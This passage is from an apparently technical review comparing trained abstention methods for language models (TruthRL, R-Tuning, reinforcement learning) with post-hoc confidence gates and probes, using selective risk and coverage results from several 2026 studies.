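TruthRL had a clearly lower selective risk than the gate because its answers were better. It was no better at selecting which questions to leave unanswered. Across all nine pairs of model and question set, 84.3% of its abstentions and 84.6% of the gate's rejections fell on questions that the original model got wrong.

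Zhang and colleagues therefore trained each model only to answer correctly and added a gate afterwards. The next table gives selective risk averaged over the nine pairs, with coverage matched to each trained method. R-Tuning and UCPO are other ways of training a model to abstain.

| Coverage matched to | Trained abstention | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, then a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
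| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a gate on the untrained model. The gate also beat TruthRL, but by a small margin that came mostly from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the gated system's risk was 5 points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3-8B but 0.3 points higher on the other two models.

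The gate's clearer advantage is that a team can adjust it without training a new model. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining required training a new model, and even then coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine cases. A team can add a gate to a model that already abstains, but the gate can only reduce coverage further, because it has no answers to accept for the questions the model declined.

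Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. For the gate, they trained a small add-on to the model on 8,000 labelled answers to predict whether an answer was correct. The baseline gate used the original model's probability of "True". Both gates used Platt scaling and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On TriviaQA, the trained gate raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%.

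These averages combine two quite different results. At the 0.65 threshold, the two gates had nearly equal coverage, each accepting answers to roughly 40% of the questions, and the error rate was 16.2% for the trained scorer and 23.0% for the baseline. At 0.85, the baseline accepted answers to only two of 2,000 questions, while the trained scorer accepted answers to 21%, with an error rate of 11.3%.

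Reinforcement learning did worse. The best of four versions answered 27.6% of the TriviaQA questions with a 22.1% error rate, and raising the threshold in its prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only two points. Terven and colleagues had already left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that step can't explain the weak response. They note that the threshold can also lose its effect on training when all the sampled responses attempt an answer. Under their version of the scoring rule, changing the threshold then shifts every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes that shift. The comparison was uneven because each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions and the scorer used 2,000. The differences between the four versions were also too uncertain to show which choices helped.

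The trained scorer also had trouble when Terven and colleagues applied it, without refitting, to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It ranked answers better than the baseline (AUROC 0.787 against 0.648), but 43% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Always abstaining would have earned more points under the scoring rule.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) report a result more favourable to training the generator. They trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger model. On mathematics, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters reached F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.85 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for separate probes. Those probes judged the question before the model answered, whereas Zhang and colleagues' probe read the model's activations at the end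 of its answer. The gap nearly closed when Yang and colleagues included methods that use answers. In one test, reinforcement learning scored 0.80 and agreement among five answers scored 0.78. The trained model's main advantage is that it can hand over a hard problem without first generating a full solution.

The training method matters because the model that learns to judge itself also has to keep solving problems. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on "solve" or "delegate" labels alone, it kept only about a tenth of its original performance in mathematics. It kept almost all of that performance when they used reinforcement learning instead.

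### What each field could take from the other

Teams that run gates could adopt the risk–coverage curve as their standard report, and providers could publish one for each default scorer. Teams could also use Zhang and colleagues' accounting when they change the generator and the gate at once, since a fall in selective risk may come entirely from better drafts. In their experiments, training for accuracy often weakened a model's own confidence signals, particularly for Llama-3.1-8B, while a probe refitted after training stayed fairly reliable. It therefore makes sense to finish training the generator before fitting the scorer.

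Most selective prediction benchmarks don't measure what happens after a system rejects a question. To test systems like those that companies run, an experiment could send each rejected question to a weaker model or a second attempt, then measure the cost, the delay, and the total number of wrong answers that reach the user. A method with the best risk–coverage curve might do worse than others on this test if the fallback also fails on the questions that the method rejects.

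*Learn then Test* could give trained abstention the guarantee it lacks. A team could run He and colleagues' model at several confidence targets on the same labelled questions, then use the method to certify the targets that keep selective risk below a ceiling. If the 90% target delivers 81% accuracy, the team would find out before launch. This takes more compute than moving a threshold over stored scores, because the model has to answer the questions again at each target.
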